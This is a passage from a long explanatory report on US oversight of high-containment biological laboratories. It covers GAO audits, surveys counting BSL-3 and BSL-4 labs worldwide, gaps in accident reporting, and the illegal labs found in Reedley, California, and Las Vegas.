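Two other assumptions affect the result: that all laboratories carry the same risk and that their accidents are independent. Risk varies, since one laboratory may run routine tests for tuberculosis while another exposes animals to airborne anthrax. Accidents can also be linked, because several laboratories may have them at once if many rely on the same faulty procedure. For a given average risk, this makes it less likely that a year has any accidents but more likely that it has several.

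The formula also treats all accidents alike, whether they expose one worker or start an outbreak. Registered entities reported 273 releases in 2024, none of which caused illness, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 could only describe a rare and serious event.

Finally, the calculation leaves out unregistered laboratories. They add to the total risk, but neither GAO nor OSTP could estimate by how much without knowing how many there were.

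### The audits of 2014 to 2017

In July 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, including safety lapses at CDC, GAO repeated that no federal body was responsible for strategic planning and oversight of high-containment laboratories, Safety+Health reported in *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. That January, GAO had found that federal oversight of registered laboratories was fragmented and duplicative. Registered laboratories could therefore face overlapping inspections while other high-containment laboratories remained unknown to the government.

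In March 2016 GAO published a review of the government's own high-containment laboratories, covering eight departments and 15 of their agencies. It checked their policies for six elements it considered essential, including incident reporting, training, inspections and control of pathogen inventories. Five departments and nine agencies had policies that lacked at least one element, and three departments and five agencies had no policy. Senior officials at five departments did not routinely receive laboratory inspection results.

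GAO made 33 recommendations, and departments have since carried out many of them. The Department of Agriculture, for example, adopted a policy in 2020 that requires its agencies to report all laboratory incidents to senior officials within two business days.

The Department of Defense's response shows that even an owner can pay less attention to its laboratories that have no select agents. GAO recommended that the department's senior officials routinely receive inspection results from these laboratories. In 2020 the department began to require inspections at least twice a year, but it left the results with each laboratory's commander or director. Its officials planned no further action, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. The officials also said that the department had no central office overseeing work with agents outside the select-agent list. The Army, Navy and Air Force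 each handled their own incidents involving those agents.

A second report in 2016 dealt with pathogens that survive treatment meant to kill them. GAO recommended better reporting of such incidents and more research on how to test whether a pathogen is still alive.

In October 2017 GAO reported on the Federal Select Agent Program itself. It worked with the National Academy of Sciences to bring together 18 experts for two days, and judged the programme against five elements of effective oversight: independence, the ability to review compliance, technical expertise, transparency and the ability to enforce rules. It found shortcomings in all five. For instance, CDC and APHIS, which ran the programme, both had laboratories registered with it, although they had reduced the conflict of interest by having APHIS lead the inspections of CDC's laboratories.

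Many of the experts also thought inspectors spent too much time counting vials. Someone could remove a small sample, grow more of the organism and leave the number of vials unchanged. GAO made 11 recommendations, and both departments agreed with them.

These recommendations concerned laboratories the government already knew about. The following month, GAO testified to Congress that the United States had still not chosen a single body to do the work GAO had proposed in 2009.

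The numbers in the 2017 audit are not comparable with earlier ones, because GAO used "laboratory" that year to mean a registered entity. The Scientist reported that the programme oversaw 276 "high-containment" laboratories, but the number had not collapsed from the 1,495 laboratories of 2010.

### The recommendation returns in 2023 and 2026

The COVID-19 pandemic gave GAO a new reason to ask about unregistered laboratories. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) covered how HHS oversees experiments that might make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause more severe disease. HHS reviewed proposals for these experiments only when researchers sought HHS funding. Officials at OSTP and the National Security Council could not tell GAO how much of this research was privately funded.

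GAO concluded that HHS might not know of privately funded laboratories outside the select-agent register, and warned of harm to public health from "unknown actors in unknown locations conducting high-risk research".

One of GAO's examples shows how much the government relied on institutions to volunteer information. In April 2021 an institution told CDC, though it didn't have to, that it planned research that could enhance SARS-CoV-2. CDC responded that November by adding viruses that combine genetic material from SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus to its list of regulated agents. If the institution hadn't come forward, CDC might not have known that anyone intended to make them.

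CDC did not list SARS-CoV-2 itself. Its officials told GAO that listing the virus would slow diagnosis and the development of treatments, because laboratories would have to report positive samples and register before doing further work. The law lets HHS exempt an institution from the rules during a public health emergency, but only for up to 60 days. Because the virus was not listed, laboratories could study it throughout the pandemic without registering.

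GAO argued that the single body it had proposed in 2009 would help the government assess the risk from privately funded research and decide whether HHS needed new powers. When GAO asked National Security Council staff about the proposal in September 2022, they said they had no position to share.

GAO repeated the proposal in the text of its 2023 report but did not include it among the three formal recommendations. These concerned clearer criteria for HHS reviews, more openness about how the reviews worked, and the limits on emergency exemptions. In March 2025 GAO still listed the first two as open. It has closed the third as implemented, because CDC asked for wider authority to grant exemptions.

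GAO published two biosafety reports in early 2026. One compared published guidance in the United States and other G20 members. The other, *High Risk Research* (2026), again examined how HHS reviews risky experiments and recommended that HHS publish more about those reviews. In that report's introduction, GAO noted that as of December 2025 the government had not implemented the earlier proposal for a single body.

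The same report shows that agencies often follow GAO's advice on pathogen research. Over the previous decade, GAO had made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of this research, and federal departments had carried out all but nine. The 2009 recommendation is too old to be included in that count.

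## How many laboratories have independent surveys counted?

Nobody has counted every high-containment laboratory in the United States, let alone in the world. The highest count, 3,515 BSL-3 and 110 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide, comes from Muluneh and colleagues in the *Journal of Public Health* in 2025, as reported in Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues' *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (2026). King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*, from a project that checked its data with the laboratories, gives a much lower total of 69 BSL-4 laboratories at the start of 2023, of which 51 were working. A search of scientific papers found 148 institutions with BSL-3 laboratories in the United States.

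These results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. None of their methods works well on a laboratory whose staff don't publish research or answer questions.

### What counts as one laboratory

In 2009, CDC's two BSL-4 facilities contained six separate laboratories, so a survey could correctly count CDC as one institution, two facilities or six laboratories. GAO counted seven working BSL-4 laboratories nationally that year, belonging to six registered entities. It must have used a larger unit than the separate laboratory, because if all six of CDC's laboratories were in use and each of the other five entities had at least one, the total would have been at least 11.

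The total in Europe also depends on what counts as one laboratory. *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe*, an article from about a decade before the King's survey, counted eight laboratories that European Union countries had approved for BSL-4 work. Together they had about 1,800 square metres of containment space, divided into at least 20 subunits that could each have been counted separately.

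A simple count treats all laboratories as equal, whatever their size. Experts told GAO that measuring floor area would avoid this problem, but the King's researchers could find that figure for only 46 of their 69 laboratories. Twenty-two of the 46 were smaller than 200 square metres, roughly the size of a singles tennis court, and nine were larger than 1,000 square metres.

Surveys also differ on whether to include laboratories that have not opened. Garbuglia and colleagues express concern that US counts of BSL-4 laboratories from 2007 and 2008 ranged from five to 12. Leaving out unfinished laboratories removes most of the disagreement. Gronvall and colleagues counted 11 in 2007, including four under construction, which leaves seven. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 in 2008, including three under construction and two whose status it could not confirm, which also leaves seven.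 GAO counted seven working laboratories in 2009. Only GAO's 2008 count of five still differs.

### Asking people and searching papers

Some biosafety officers in GAO's 2007 web survey reported having unregistered laboratories. This is good evidence that such laboratories exist, because a biosafety officer would know about them and has little reason to invent one. But the survey does not give a total, because GAO could only ask contacts it could find, and a company that kept quiet about its laboratory was unlikely to be among them.

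A 2015 USA Today investigation found more than 200 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in the United States, according to Schuerger, Abdulla and Puglisi (2022) in *Mapping Biosafety Level-3 Laboratories by Publications*. That is a small fraction of the 1,495 registered laboratories GAO reported for 2010. The newspaper may have missed many laboratories, or counted as one laboratory what an institution would register as several.

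Schuerger and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked for laboratories in the scientific literature instead. They searched the text of about two million English-language articles from 2006 to 2021 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for variants of "biosafety level 3" and "BSL-3". For each matching paper, they identified the institution whose laboratory had done the work and checked the paper's methods to confirm it. They preferred to miss an institution rather than list one wrongly.

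The search found 148 institutions with BSL-3 laboratories in the United States, 69 in China and 18 in India. No other country had more than 17. The figures for all 58 countries and territories add up to about 435 institutions. A university counts once in this total, however many BSL-3 rooms it has.

The method misses a laboratory if its staff publish nothing, publish only in another language, or leave the biosafety level out of their papers. Schuerger and colleagues found only four institutions in Russia and suggest that Russian scientists may publish in Russian or do classified work. They also warn that the search misses many diagnostic and reference laboratories, which test samples and seldom write papers. Ethiopia, for example, does not appear in their results, but a table from the US National Academies lists at least two BSL-3 laboratories there that hold no select agents.

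The US figure is also biased, because the search works best on laboratories with federal money. Schuerger and colleagues think the figure is high mainly because federal grant policies require researchers to publish their findings, and often detailed methods too. A company that pays for its own research need not publish. The search found some companies, but it is probably least reliable for the laboratories that the government knows least about.

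### Mapping the BSL-4 laboratories

BSL-4 laboratories are fewer and more conspicuous than BSL-3 laboratories, so a complete list of them is more realistic. Researchers at King's College London and George Mason University launched Global BioLabs, a public map of BSL-4 laboratories, in May 2021. They started with this narrow category and hoped to cover BSL-3 laboratories later, according to Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19's origins, experts say it's time to tighten up biosecurity*.

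The researchers began with lists from earlier studies, then read institutions' websites and searched the literature and the internet. They wrote to the laboratories to confirm the details and asked an international group of experts to review the results. The researchers used the criteria for maximum containment in the World Health Organization (WHO) biosafety manual because countries define the term differently.

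They found 59 laboratories in 23 countries in 2021 and 69 in 27 countries at the start of 2023. Both totals include laboratories that were still under construction or only planned. The 2023 figures break down as follows:

| Region | Working | Under construction | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| North America | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Asia | 9 | 0 | 11 |
| Oceania | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Africa | 2 | 1 | 0 |
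| South America | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **51** | **3** | **15** |

Governments own most of the laboratories. Of the 66 whose owners the researchers could identify, 41 were government public health laboratories, 13 were defence laboratories, ten belonged to universities and two were private. The low private figure fits CDC's view that a BSL-4 laboratory costs too much to build without a specific need. But private laboratories may also be the easiest to miss, since a company has less reason than a public health institute to describe its facilities online.

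Of the 62 laboratories with known locations, 46 were or would be in urban areas, which the researchers defined as places where more than 50,000 people live within 2.5 miles.

The project also scores countries on how they manage biological risk. Only a quarter of the countries with BSL-4 laboratories scored well on biosafety and biosecurity, according to George Mason University's *A New Interactive Map Reveals Where the Deadliest Germs Are Studied* (2021). For the 2023 edition, the researchers based their scores on national legislation and found that countries generally had stronger rules on preventing accidents than on preventing theft and misuse. Only one of the 27 countries had comprehensive legislation on dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause harm. Most of the planned laboratories were in countries with relatively low scores for governance and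 stability.

Garbuglia and colleagues report that Australia and Canada received 18 points for biosafety and Saudi Arabia received one. For biosecurity, the United States and France received the maximum of 18 points and Gabon received one. The United States received full marks even though its government has no count of its BSL-3 laboratories, which shows the limits of scoring a country by its laws.

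The 2023 edition added 57 laboratories whose operators describe them as "BSL-3+" or "BSL-3 enhanced". These are BSL-3 laboratories with extra precautions for riskier work, most often on highly pathogenic bird flu. Twenty-five belonged to universities and four were private. No international guidance defines the term, so one laboratory may use it while another with the same equipment and experiments does not. The figure of 57 is best read as a count of the laboratories that use the label and that the researchers could find.

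There is little official reporting to check the map against. The King's researchers note that states declare BSL-4 laboratories, but not BSL-3+ ones, in annual exchanges under the treaty that bans biological weapons. RAND's 2025 commentary *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* says there is no international requirement to report BSL-4 laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues still used the project's 2023 figure in September 2026, when it was more than three years old.

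### How fast the number of BSL-4 laboratories has grown

The Japan Times (2023) compared the 69 laboratories of 2023 with only 25 about a decade earlier, which would be almost a threefold increase. This probably exaggerates the growth, because 18 of the 69 were not yet working. The figure of 25 is also doubtful, because *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives a total of 38 from data collected in 2010 and 2011, including ten in the United States and 14 in Europe.

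If all of those 38 were working, the number rose by about a third, to 51, by 2023. Even that may overstate how much was built. By these figures, Europe accounts for ten of the 13 additions, having gone from 14 laboratories to 24. The earlier article on European laboratories reported at least four on the way, in the Netherlands, Italy and Germany. Some of the other additions may be older laboratories that the first survey missed or left out under a narrower definition.

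Announcements alone could account for the increase in the count from 59 to 69 between 2021 and 2023. Nine countries had announced 12 new BSL-4 laboratories since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and governments sometimes cancel or postpone such projects.

Even so, the number has clearly grown over the long term. The United States had two BSL-4 laboratories before 1990, according to GAO figures in *Oversight Without Obstruction*, and seven working ones by 2009. If every project on the 2023 list goes ahead and no laboratory closes, Asia will have 20, more than North America.

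### Where the count of 3,625 comes from

Muluneh and colleagues counted 3,515 BSL-3 and 110 BSL-4 laboratories, for a total of 3,625. Muluneh's biosecurity group at the University of New South Wales in Sydney has also mapped veterinary laboratories (Sims, Goshu Muluneh and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping Veterinary Microbiology Laboratories in the World for Enhanced Infectious Disease Surveillance*).

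Focal Points' *Study Finds 3,625 High-Containment Biolabs Worldwide* gives more detail. It is a newsletter article by a campaigner against gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new properties. The newsletter is partisan. Its main totals match those in Garbuglia and colleagues' review, but figures that appear only in the newsletter deserve less confidence.

Muluneh and colleagues counted 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries, 41 more than Global BioLabs, which published two years earlier. New projects may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Muluneh and colleagues placed 46 per cent of their BSL-4 laboratories, or about 51, in WHO's European Region, while Global BioLabs had found 26 in Europe, only two of them unfinished. The WHO region also includes Central Asia, but Global BioLabs listed too few laboratories there to close the gap. For new projects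 to explain the difference, Europe would have had to add more than 20 BSL-4 laboratories in about two years.

A difference in units or definitions is more likely. Focal Points reports that Muluneh and colleagues counted 13 BSL-4 laboratories in the United Kingdom and 17 in the United States, which is more than Global BioLabs found in all of North America. A 2012 list in *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* has only four British locations. It lists Porton Down once, although two government bodies had laboratories there. Muluneh and colleagues may have counted separate units at such sites, or included laboratories that did not meet the WHO criteria. Either way, the figure of 110 is weak evidence that the number of BSL-4 sites has jumped since 2023.

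Muluneh and colleagues placed 47.1 per cent of the 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories, or about 1,656, in the United States. That is within 1 per cent of GAO's 2008 figure of 1,643 BSL-3 laboratories registered with CDC and the Department of Agriculture combined.

This could be a coincidence, and neither Garbuglia and colleagues nor Focal Points gives the source of the US figure. But Focal Points also reports that location and pathogen details were publicly available for only 955 of the BSL-3 laboratories, or about 27 per cent. Researchers who build a list one laboratory at a time would normally know where each one is, so these researchers may have taken whole national totals from other sources, including an official total for the US.

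If the US figure comes from the select-agent register, it leaves out any unregistered laboratories and is many years out of date. A reader who found that it matched the register might conclude that almost all laboratories were registered, when both numbers came from the same source.

*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* uses the registered figure as if it covered the whole country. It estimates that the world has several thousand BSL-3 laboratories and cites "1,362 in the US alone in 2008" in support, but that was GAO's count of only those registered with CDC.

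The distribution between countries is another reason for caution. Focal Points puts the British share at 17.2 per cent, which would be about 605 BSL-3 laboratories, yet Schuerger and colleagues found only five British institutions that had published BSL-3 work. That is about 120 laboratories for each publishing institution, compared with 11 in the United States. The remaining 147 countries would share about 1,255 laboratories, or fewer than nine each on average. The United States and the United Kingdom may dominate the count because they have many laboratories, because they publish better records, or both.

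### Estimating laboratories that appear on no list

Researchers can sometimes estimate a full total from two incomplete lists. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch already have marks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one list names 120 laboratories and another names 80, and that 48 laboratories appear on both. The first list then contains 48 of the 80 on the second, or 60 per cent. If it is equally good at finding all other laboratories, its 120 names are 60 per cent of the total, which must be 200. In general, if the lists have *A* and *B* names and *M* names in common, the estimated total is:

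*N* = *A* × *B* ÷ *M*

In this example the two lists together name 152 different laboratories, so the estimate implies that another 48 are on neither.

The method assumes that every laboratory has some chance of appearing on each list, and that being on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Both assumptions are probably false for high-containment laboratories. The table shows how this would affect the estimate if the lists still had 120 and 80 names. All the numbers are invented.

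| Case | Names on both lists | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 48 | 200 | 200 |
| The same, plus 200 secret laboratories that can appear on neither list | 48 | 200 | 400 |
| 100 prominent laboratories and 300 obscure ones | 64 | 150 | 400 |
| Laboratories on one list tend to stay off the other | 24 | 400 | 200 |

In the second case, the secret laboratories double the true total but don't change the estimate. The researchers would find no sign of the mistake in either list.

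The third case is closer to the situation of companies that rarely publish. Suppose the first list names 90 of the prominent laboratories and 30 of the obscure ones, while the second names 70 prominent and ten obscure. Within each group the lists are independent, so 63 prominent laboratories and one obscure one appear on both. The lists overlap mainly because the same laboratories are easy to find twice, yet the overlap makes the lists look nearly complete.

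The fourth case could arise if researchers compared the select-agent register with published papers. Schuerger and colleagues point out that laboratories working with select agents might not publish. The overlap would then be small even if few laboratories were missing from both lists, and the estimate would be too high. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If one list gives a university's name and the other gives the name of a building on its campus, researchers may count the same laboratory twice. If they missed 12 of the 48 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 200 to about 267.

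The Federal Select Agent Program had approved 181 entities for BSL-3 work in 2024, and Schuerger and colleagues found 148 US institutions in papers from 2006 to 2021. The dates differ, and an entity is not quite the same as an institution, but the units are similar enough for a rough comparison. Depending on the overlap, the two lists together would contain between 181 names, if all 148 institutions were among the approved entities, and 329, if none were.

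The government has the names on the register, so it could narrow this range by matching them with the names in the papers. Any institution that had published BSL-3 work but was not registered might have an unregistered laboratory. Someone would still need to check whether the laboratory was open and whether the researchers had used their own building or a partner's. The confirmed cases would give a minimum number of unregistered laboratories that did not depend on either of the assumptions behind the estimate.

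### Should the map be public?

The security objection to a public map is that it could help someone steal a pathogen or attack a laboratory. The facts may already be public, but a map saves an attacker the work of finding and combining them.

This objection is fairly weak for BSL-4 laboratories, because an attacker who could get past their security could probably find their addresses without help. Gregory Koblentz, one of the researchers behind Global BioLabs, said in George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022) that the map relied on publicly available information. Most of these laboratories are large public investments, and governments often announce them before construction begins.

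The objection is stronger for BSL-3 laboratories. There are far more of them, they attract less attention, and those without select agents do not have to write the security plans that the register requires. A map that named the pathogens at each one could show a thief which laboratories held dangerous pathogens with little security. A public map may therefore add the most risk at the same laboratories where it would add the most to public knowledge. Leaving out pathogens, room numbers and exact addresses would reduce this risk but make it harder for researchers to match one list with another.

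A public map, unlike a confidential one, lets residents and local emergency services learn that a laboratory is nearby and lets outsiders correct mistakes. It can also help people check political claims. The Global BioLabs website normally had about 2,000 visits a month, but it had more than 30,000 in March 2022. King's College London attributes the surge to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its unfounded allegations that Ukrainian public health laboratories were developing biological weapons.

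Focal Points presented Muluneh and colleagues' count as grounds for an immediate worldwide moratorium on gain-of-function research, but a count of buildings does not show how many are used for such research.

A volunteer project also cannot make laboratories answer its questions. A government could require owners to report, keep the addresses confidential and publish only the totals. This would resolve most of the security objection and give a better count than any public map has so far.

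## What is known about accidents and illegal work in unregistered laboratories?

Nobody has reliable figures for accidents in unregistered US laboratories. Registered entities must report every release of a select agent to the Federal Select Agent Program, but a company studying tuberculosis does not have to. Official figures therefore cover only laboratories the government knows about. Published case reports describe some accidents at other laboratories, mostly those that someone chose to write up.

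Evidence of illegal work comes mainly from two sites linked to one man, a warehouse in Reedley, California, and a house in Las Vegas. Officials discovered the warehouse after noticing a garden hose, and learned of the house from a cleaner's tip.

### Who has to report an accident

CDC received 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven involved laboratory-acquired infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person.

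That is about 91 reports a year, compared with 273 in 2024. The number of registered entities fell over that period, so the increase is probably due partly to broader definitions and a greater readiness to report. Even among registered laboratories, then, the number of reports is an uncertain measure of the number of accidents.

Unregistered laboratories may still have to report some accidents under other rules. Institutions bound by the NIH Guidelines must report significant accidents with genetically modified material to NIH, and private employers must tell OSHA if a worker dies or is hospitalized because of the job. Doctors must report many infectious diseases to health departments. But nobody combines these reports into a count of accidents at high-containment laboratories.

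Most other countries have even less information about accidents. Few require laboratories to report them, according to *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that earlier lists of accidents are also incomplete, partly because the case studies behind them depend on people reporting their own accidents.

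Uneven reporting could make unregistered laboratories look safer than they are. Suppose 100 registered laboratories have ten accidents in a year and report nine, while 100 unregistered laboratories have 20 and only one becomes public. The record would then contain nine times as many accidents at the registered laboratories, although they had half as many.

### What published reports can show

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) covers accidents described in scientific papers and online reports in English, Chinese and German. It reports that 309 people were infected with a total of 51 pathogens, and eight of these people died. It also reports 16 escapes of pathogens from containment.

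Most of the infections did not involve pathogens that call for high containment. Blacksell and colleagues placed 251 of the 309 in risk group 2, a category for pathogens that rarely cause serious disease. At most 54 involved a pathogen that at least one country places in risk group 3 or 4. More than a third of the infections, 109, came from one *Salmonella* outbreak among students in teaching laboratories and staff in clinical laboratories across 38 US states.

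The United States had 238 of the 309 infections. This may be because it has many laboratories or because it publishes a great deal, and the review cannot separate the two effects. Africa had five infections and Australia had four.

Blacksell and colleagues recorded the pathogen, cause and place of each infection, but not the laboratory's biosafety level or whether it had registered with a government. For the United States, the pathogens provide some of this missing information. At least 215 of the 238 US infections, or 90 per cent, involved organisms such as *Salmonella*, dengue virus and Zika virus that are not select agents, so the select-agent rules would not have required anyone to report the infections.

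Most published US infections fell outside the one federal system designed to collect reports of releases. That does not mean that unregistered laboratories cause 90 per cent of infections, since a university registered for anthrax may also teach students with *Salmonella*.

By contrast, three-quarters of the 16 escapes involved risk group 3 pathogens, according to Garbuglia and colleagues, and all but the three poliovirus escapes involved organisms that are on the US select agent list or were until 2025. These organisms may escape more often, but it is at least as likely that people investigate and publish escapes of dangerous organisms such as anthrax but not of milder ones.

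Some of the infections occurred in lawful high-containment laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues describe SARS infections at laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China after the 2003 epidemic. The United States did not add the SARS virus to its select-agent list until 2012, so a US laboratory that had a similar accident at the time would not have had to report it to the select-agent programme.

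Published reports may well miss a third of infections, even at laboratories that must report them to CDC. Blacksell and colleagues found at most 23 US infections that could have involved a select agent. If infections at registered entities had continued at the official 2004–2010 rate for the whole period of the review, there would have been about 34. This comparison is rough because the true rate may have changed. For laboratories with no duty to report, there is no official figure to compare with the published record.

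Some of the same researchers later counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024, more than twice the earlier total (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*). The three extra years probably do not explain an increase that large, so the total seems to depend heavily on how researchers search and what they include.

The two reviews also differ on why infections happen. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69 per cent of infections to procedural errors, including suspected as well as confirmed breaches of safety rules. Dhawan and colleagues concluded that most causes were unknown or under-reported. Neither review can show whether unregistered laboratories are more or less careful than registered ones.

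### The infection that Texas A&M did not report

Registered laboratories do not always report accidents. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University, a registered entity, caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber in which researchers had exposed mice to airborne *Brucella*. The bacteria were select agents at the time, so the university had to report the infection immediately, but it did not tell CDC until April 2007.

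It did so only after the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, requested its records under Texas's public information law. The university had also failed to report that three other workers had antibodies suggesting exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, another select agent. CDC suspended all the university's work with select agents in June 2007, and the university paid a $1 million fine in 2008.

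Rhodes presented the case to Congress in 2007 as evidence of barriers to reporting. One barrier was confusion over what counted as an exposure, which HHS later addressed by revising its definition.

The case is a reason to distrust low accident figures from any laboratory, registered or not. Because this laboratory was registered, once the infection became public CDC could enforce the laboratory's duty to report, inspect the site and suspend its permission to work. An unregistered company would not have had to report the infection to the programme, and outsiders could not have obtained its records in the same way, because public information laws generally apply only to public bodies.

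### The warehouse in Reedley

The Reedley case began in December 2022, when a city code enforcement officer, Jesalyn Harper, noticed a building violation. A garden hose was coming through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to have been vacant for more than a decade. Workers let her in, and she found laboratory equipment, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice.

The fullest account is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It identifies the man in charge as Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen wanted in Canada who called himself David He. His company sold COVID-19 and pregnancy tests.

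Inspectors had seen part of the operation earlier, when the company was still in Fresno and a customer's lawsuit led to a court-ordered inspection. They found refrigerators with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, according to *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*, a report by the Las Vegas television station KTNV. Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and changed its name.

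Harper reported what she had found to Fresno County and the FBI. Local officials told the committee that, about two months later, the FBI said it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. Local officials obtained a warrant and inspected the warehouse on 16 March 2023. They found 31 refrigerators and freezers, some of which later failed because the wiring could not supply enough power.

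CDC inspectors arrived on 2 May, nearly seven weeks after that inspection and about five months after Harper's first visit. Local officials said CDC had refused to speak to them and had hung up on them several times. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, CDC responded only after Jim Costa, the local member of Congress, intervened.

The account of the phone calls comes from officials who were in dispute with CDC. There is stronger evidence, including court filings and emails, for the inspection dates and for CDC's refusal to test the samples.

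Reedley and Fresno County had to arrange the clean-up themselves. It cost $350,000 and was followed by a $30 million lawsuit over the destroyed material, according to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026). A court had dismissed the suit by February 2026. State health officials began removing the last test kits that November, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

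### What rests on labels alone

The CDC reported "at least 20 potentially infectious agents" at Reedley, but it took the list from labels and did not test any samples. Many vials had no label, and others were labeled in a code to which officials never found a full key. The local authorities destroyed the samples in July 2023, so they can no longer be tested.

| Claim about Reedley | What it rests on |
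|---|---|
| At least 20 pathogens, including HIV, tuberculosis and malaria | Labels that CDC read |
| The tuberculosis and SARS-CoV-2 samples came from patients and were not cultures | CDC's judgement of their appearance |
| No evidence of select agents | CDC saw no label naming one |
| A freezer marked "Ebola" | Written statements; no photograph |
| Mice engineered to catch COVID-19 | A worker's remark |
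| Contents of the coded and unlabelled vials | Nothing |

The Ebola claim is the most serious and has some of the weakest support. Local officials and contractors said they found the freezer marked "Ebola" during the clean-up, two months after CDC's visit. The sealed silver bags inside did not carry the word. An official emailed CDC on the afternoon of 6 July, and CDC replied the next morning that it would normally look for a label on the vial. By then the local authorities had destroyed the contents.

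Later news reports have sometimes blurred these distinctions. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) says CDC's investigators found the Ebola freezer, but CDC told local officials that it did not recall seeing one.

The purpose of the collection is also uncertain. The committee found that the company imported finished tests and relabelled them, which required no pathogens. It judged that the labelled pathogens, apart from the supposed Ebola samples, were inconsistent with a bioweapons programme. One worker said that he and his children fell ill around the time he was looking after the mice, but he stopped talking to officials and the committee reported no diagnosis.

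### How far CDC's authority went

CDC gave different reasons for not testing the samples. In an email, its officials wrote that they saw no urgent need to test because most of the material they could identify was neither subject to the select-agent rules nor a serious threat to public health. Local officials said a CDC official told them in September 2023 that CDC could not legally test a sample unless its label named a select agent.

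Nicole Zieba, Reedley's city manager, asked whether a terrorist could then escape CDC's authority by removing the label from a deadly virus. The official agreed that this was a known gap. The committee thought the official had misread the law. It found no law against testing unlabelled samples and noted that CDC had tested unlabelled material during the 2001 anthrax attacks.

The committee's reading seems more plausible, since it would be hard to regulate select agents without the power to identify them. But permission to test would not have required CDC to test, and the agency could still have decided that the visible labels did not justify the effort.

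None of the pathogens on CDC's list was a select agent, so if the labels were accurate, Zhu did not have to register. The Reedley laboratory was illegal for other reasons, including that the company had no state licence for laboratory work and threw away dead mice without using a licensed medical waste contractor.

Import rules were another possible way to detect the site. CDC found insufficient evidence that the company had imported pathogens without a permit, while the committee said documents at the warehouse showed that it had. CDC planned to put the company on a watch list in case it applied for a permit. The committee pointed out that the list would not reveal an importer who never applied.

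The committee concluded that nobody knew whether other such sites existed, because the country had no system to monitor for them. GAO had been reporting similar findings since 2007, although it was mainly concerned with lawful laboratories. Costa has since introduced a bill on high-containment laboratories, and Fresno and Fresno County have passed ordinances on private ones.

### The house in Las Vegas

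On 31 January 2026 police and the FBI searched a short-term rental house in Las Vegas and found refrigerators, vials and containers of unidentified liquids, mostly in the garage. According to Spears's *Police source describes falling 'deathly ill' after entering garage*, a KTNV report based on court records, a woman who had cleaned the house had tipped off the FBI three weeks earlier. She said she and another worker had become seriously ill in April 2025, a few days after entering the garage. Investigators have not published any medical finding that supports her account.

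Property records connect the house to Zhu through its owner, a company registered to David He, the name Zhu used in Reedley. Spears also cites police records indicating that Zhu phoned the property manager, Ori Solomon, about 467 times from jail over the previous year. Investigators suspected that the material was left over from Reedley or from an abandoned plan to open a medical laboratory in Las Vegas. Zhu's lawyer told the Associated Press that his client was not involved in any laboratory at the house.

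This time the government tested the samples, and the FBI found mostly components for diagnostic test kits, along with influenza vaccine components and some older influenza samples, according to KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab*. Genetic sequencing showed that the influenza viruses were neither new nor engineered, and the FBI saw no sign of a continuing threat to public health. Some biological samples carried personal information from local medical facilities, which raised questions about how anyone had obtained them.

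The results are much less alarming than the first reports of a secret biolab. They are a reason not to assume the worst about the untested vials in Reedley, but they don't show what those vials contained, since the two sites may have held different things.

The delay in finding the house is more troubling. Zhu had been in custody since October 2023, and a congressional committee had investigated his companies. According to the Fresno Bee, Zieba said that anyone searching public records could have connected the house to Reedley. Paying guests used the house, and if the cleaner's account is right, the material was in the garage for at least nine months before the search.

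### The criminal cases

A federal jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts in May 2026, but none was for running a laboratory. Nine were for wire fraud or conspiracy to commit it, two for distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one for lying to the Food and Drug Administration about his identity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026), he had sold $3.8 million worth of faulty COVID-19 tests and faced up to 31 years in prison.

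The Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026) reported that prosecutors never charged him with operating an illicit biolab and that his lawyer has denied he operated one. In October 2026 his lawyers asked for a new trial. The court set a hearing on that request for 16 November and postponed his sentencing to 14 December, according to KMJ.

Prosecutors also dropped federal gun charges against Solomon, the property manager, but may refile them. He still faced a Nevada charge of improperly disposing of hazardous waste at the time of KTNV's report, *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped*.

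### What two improvised sites can show

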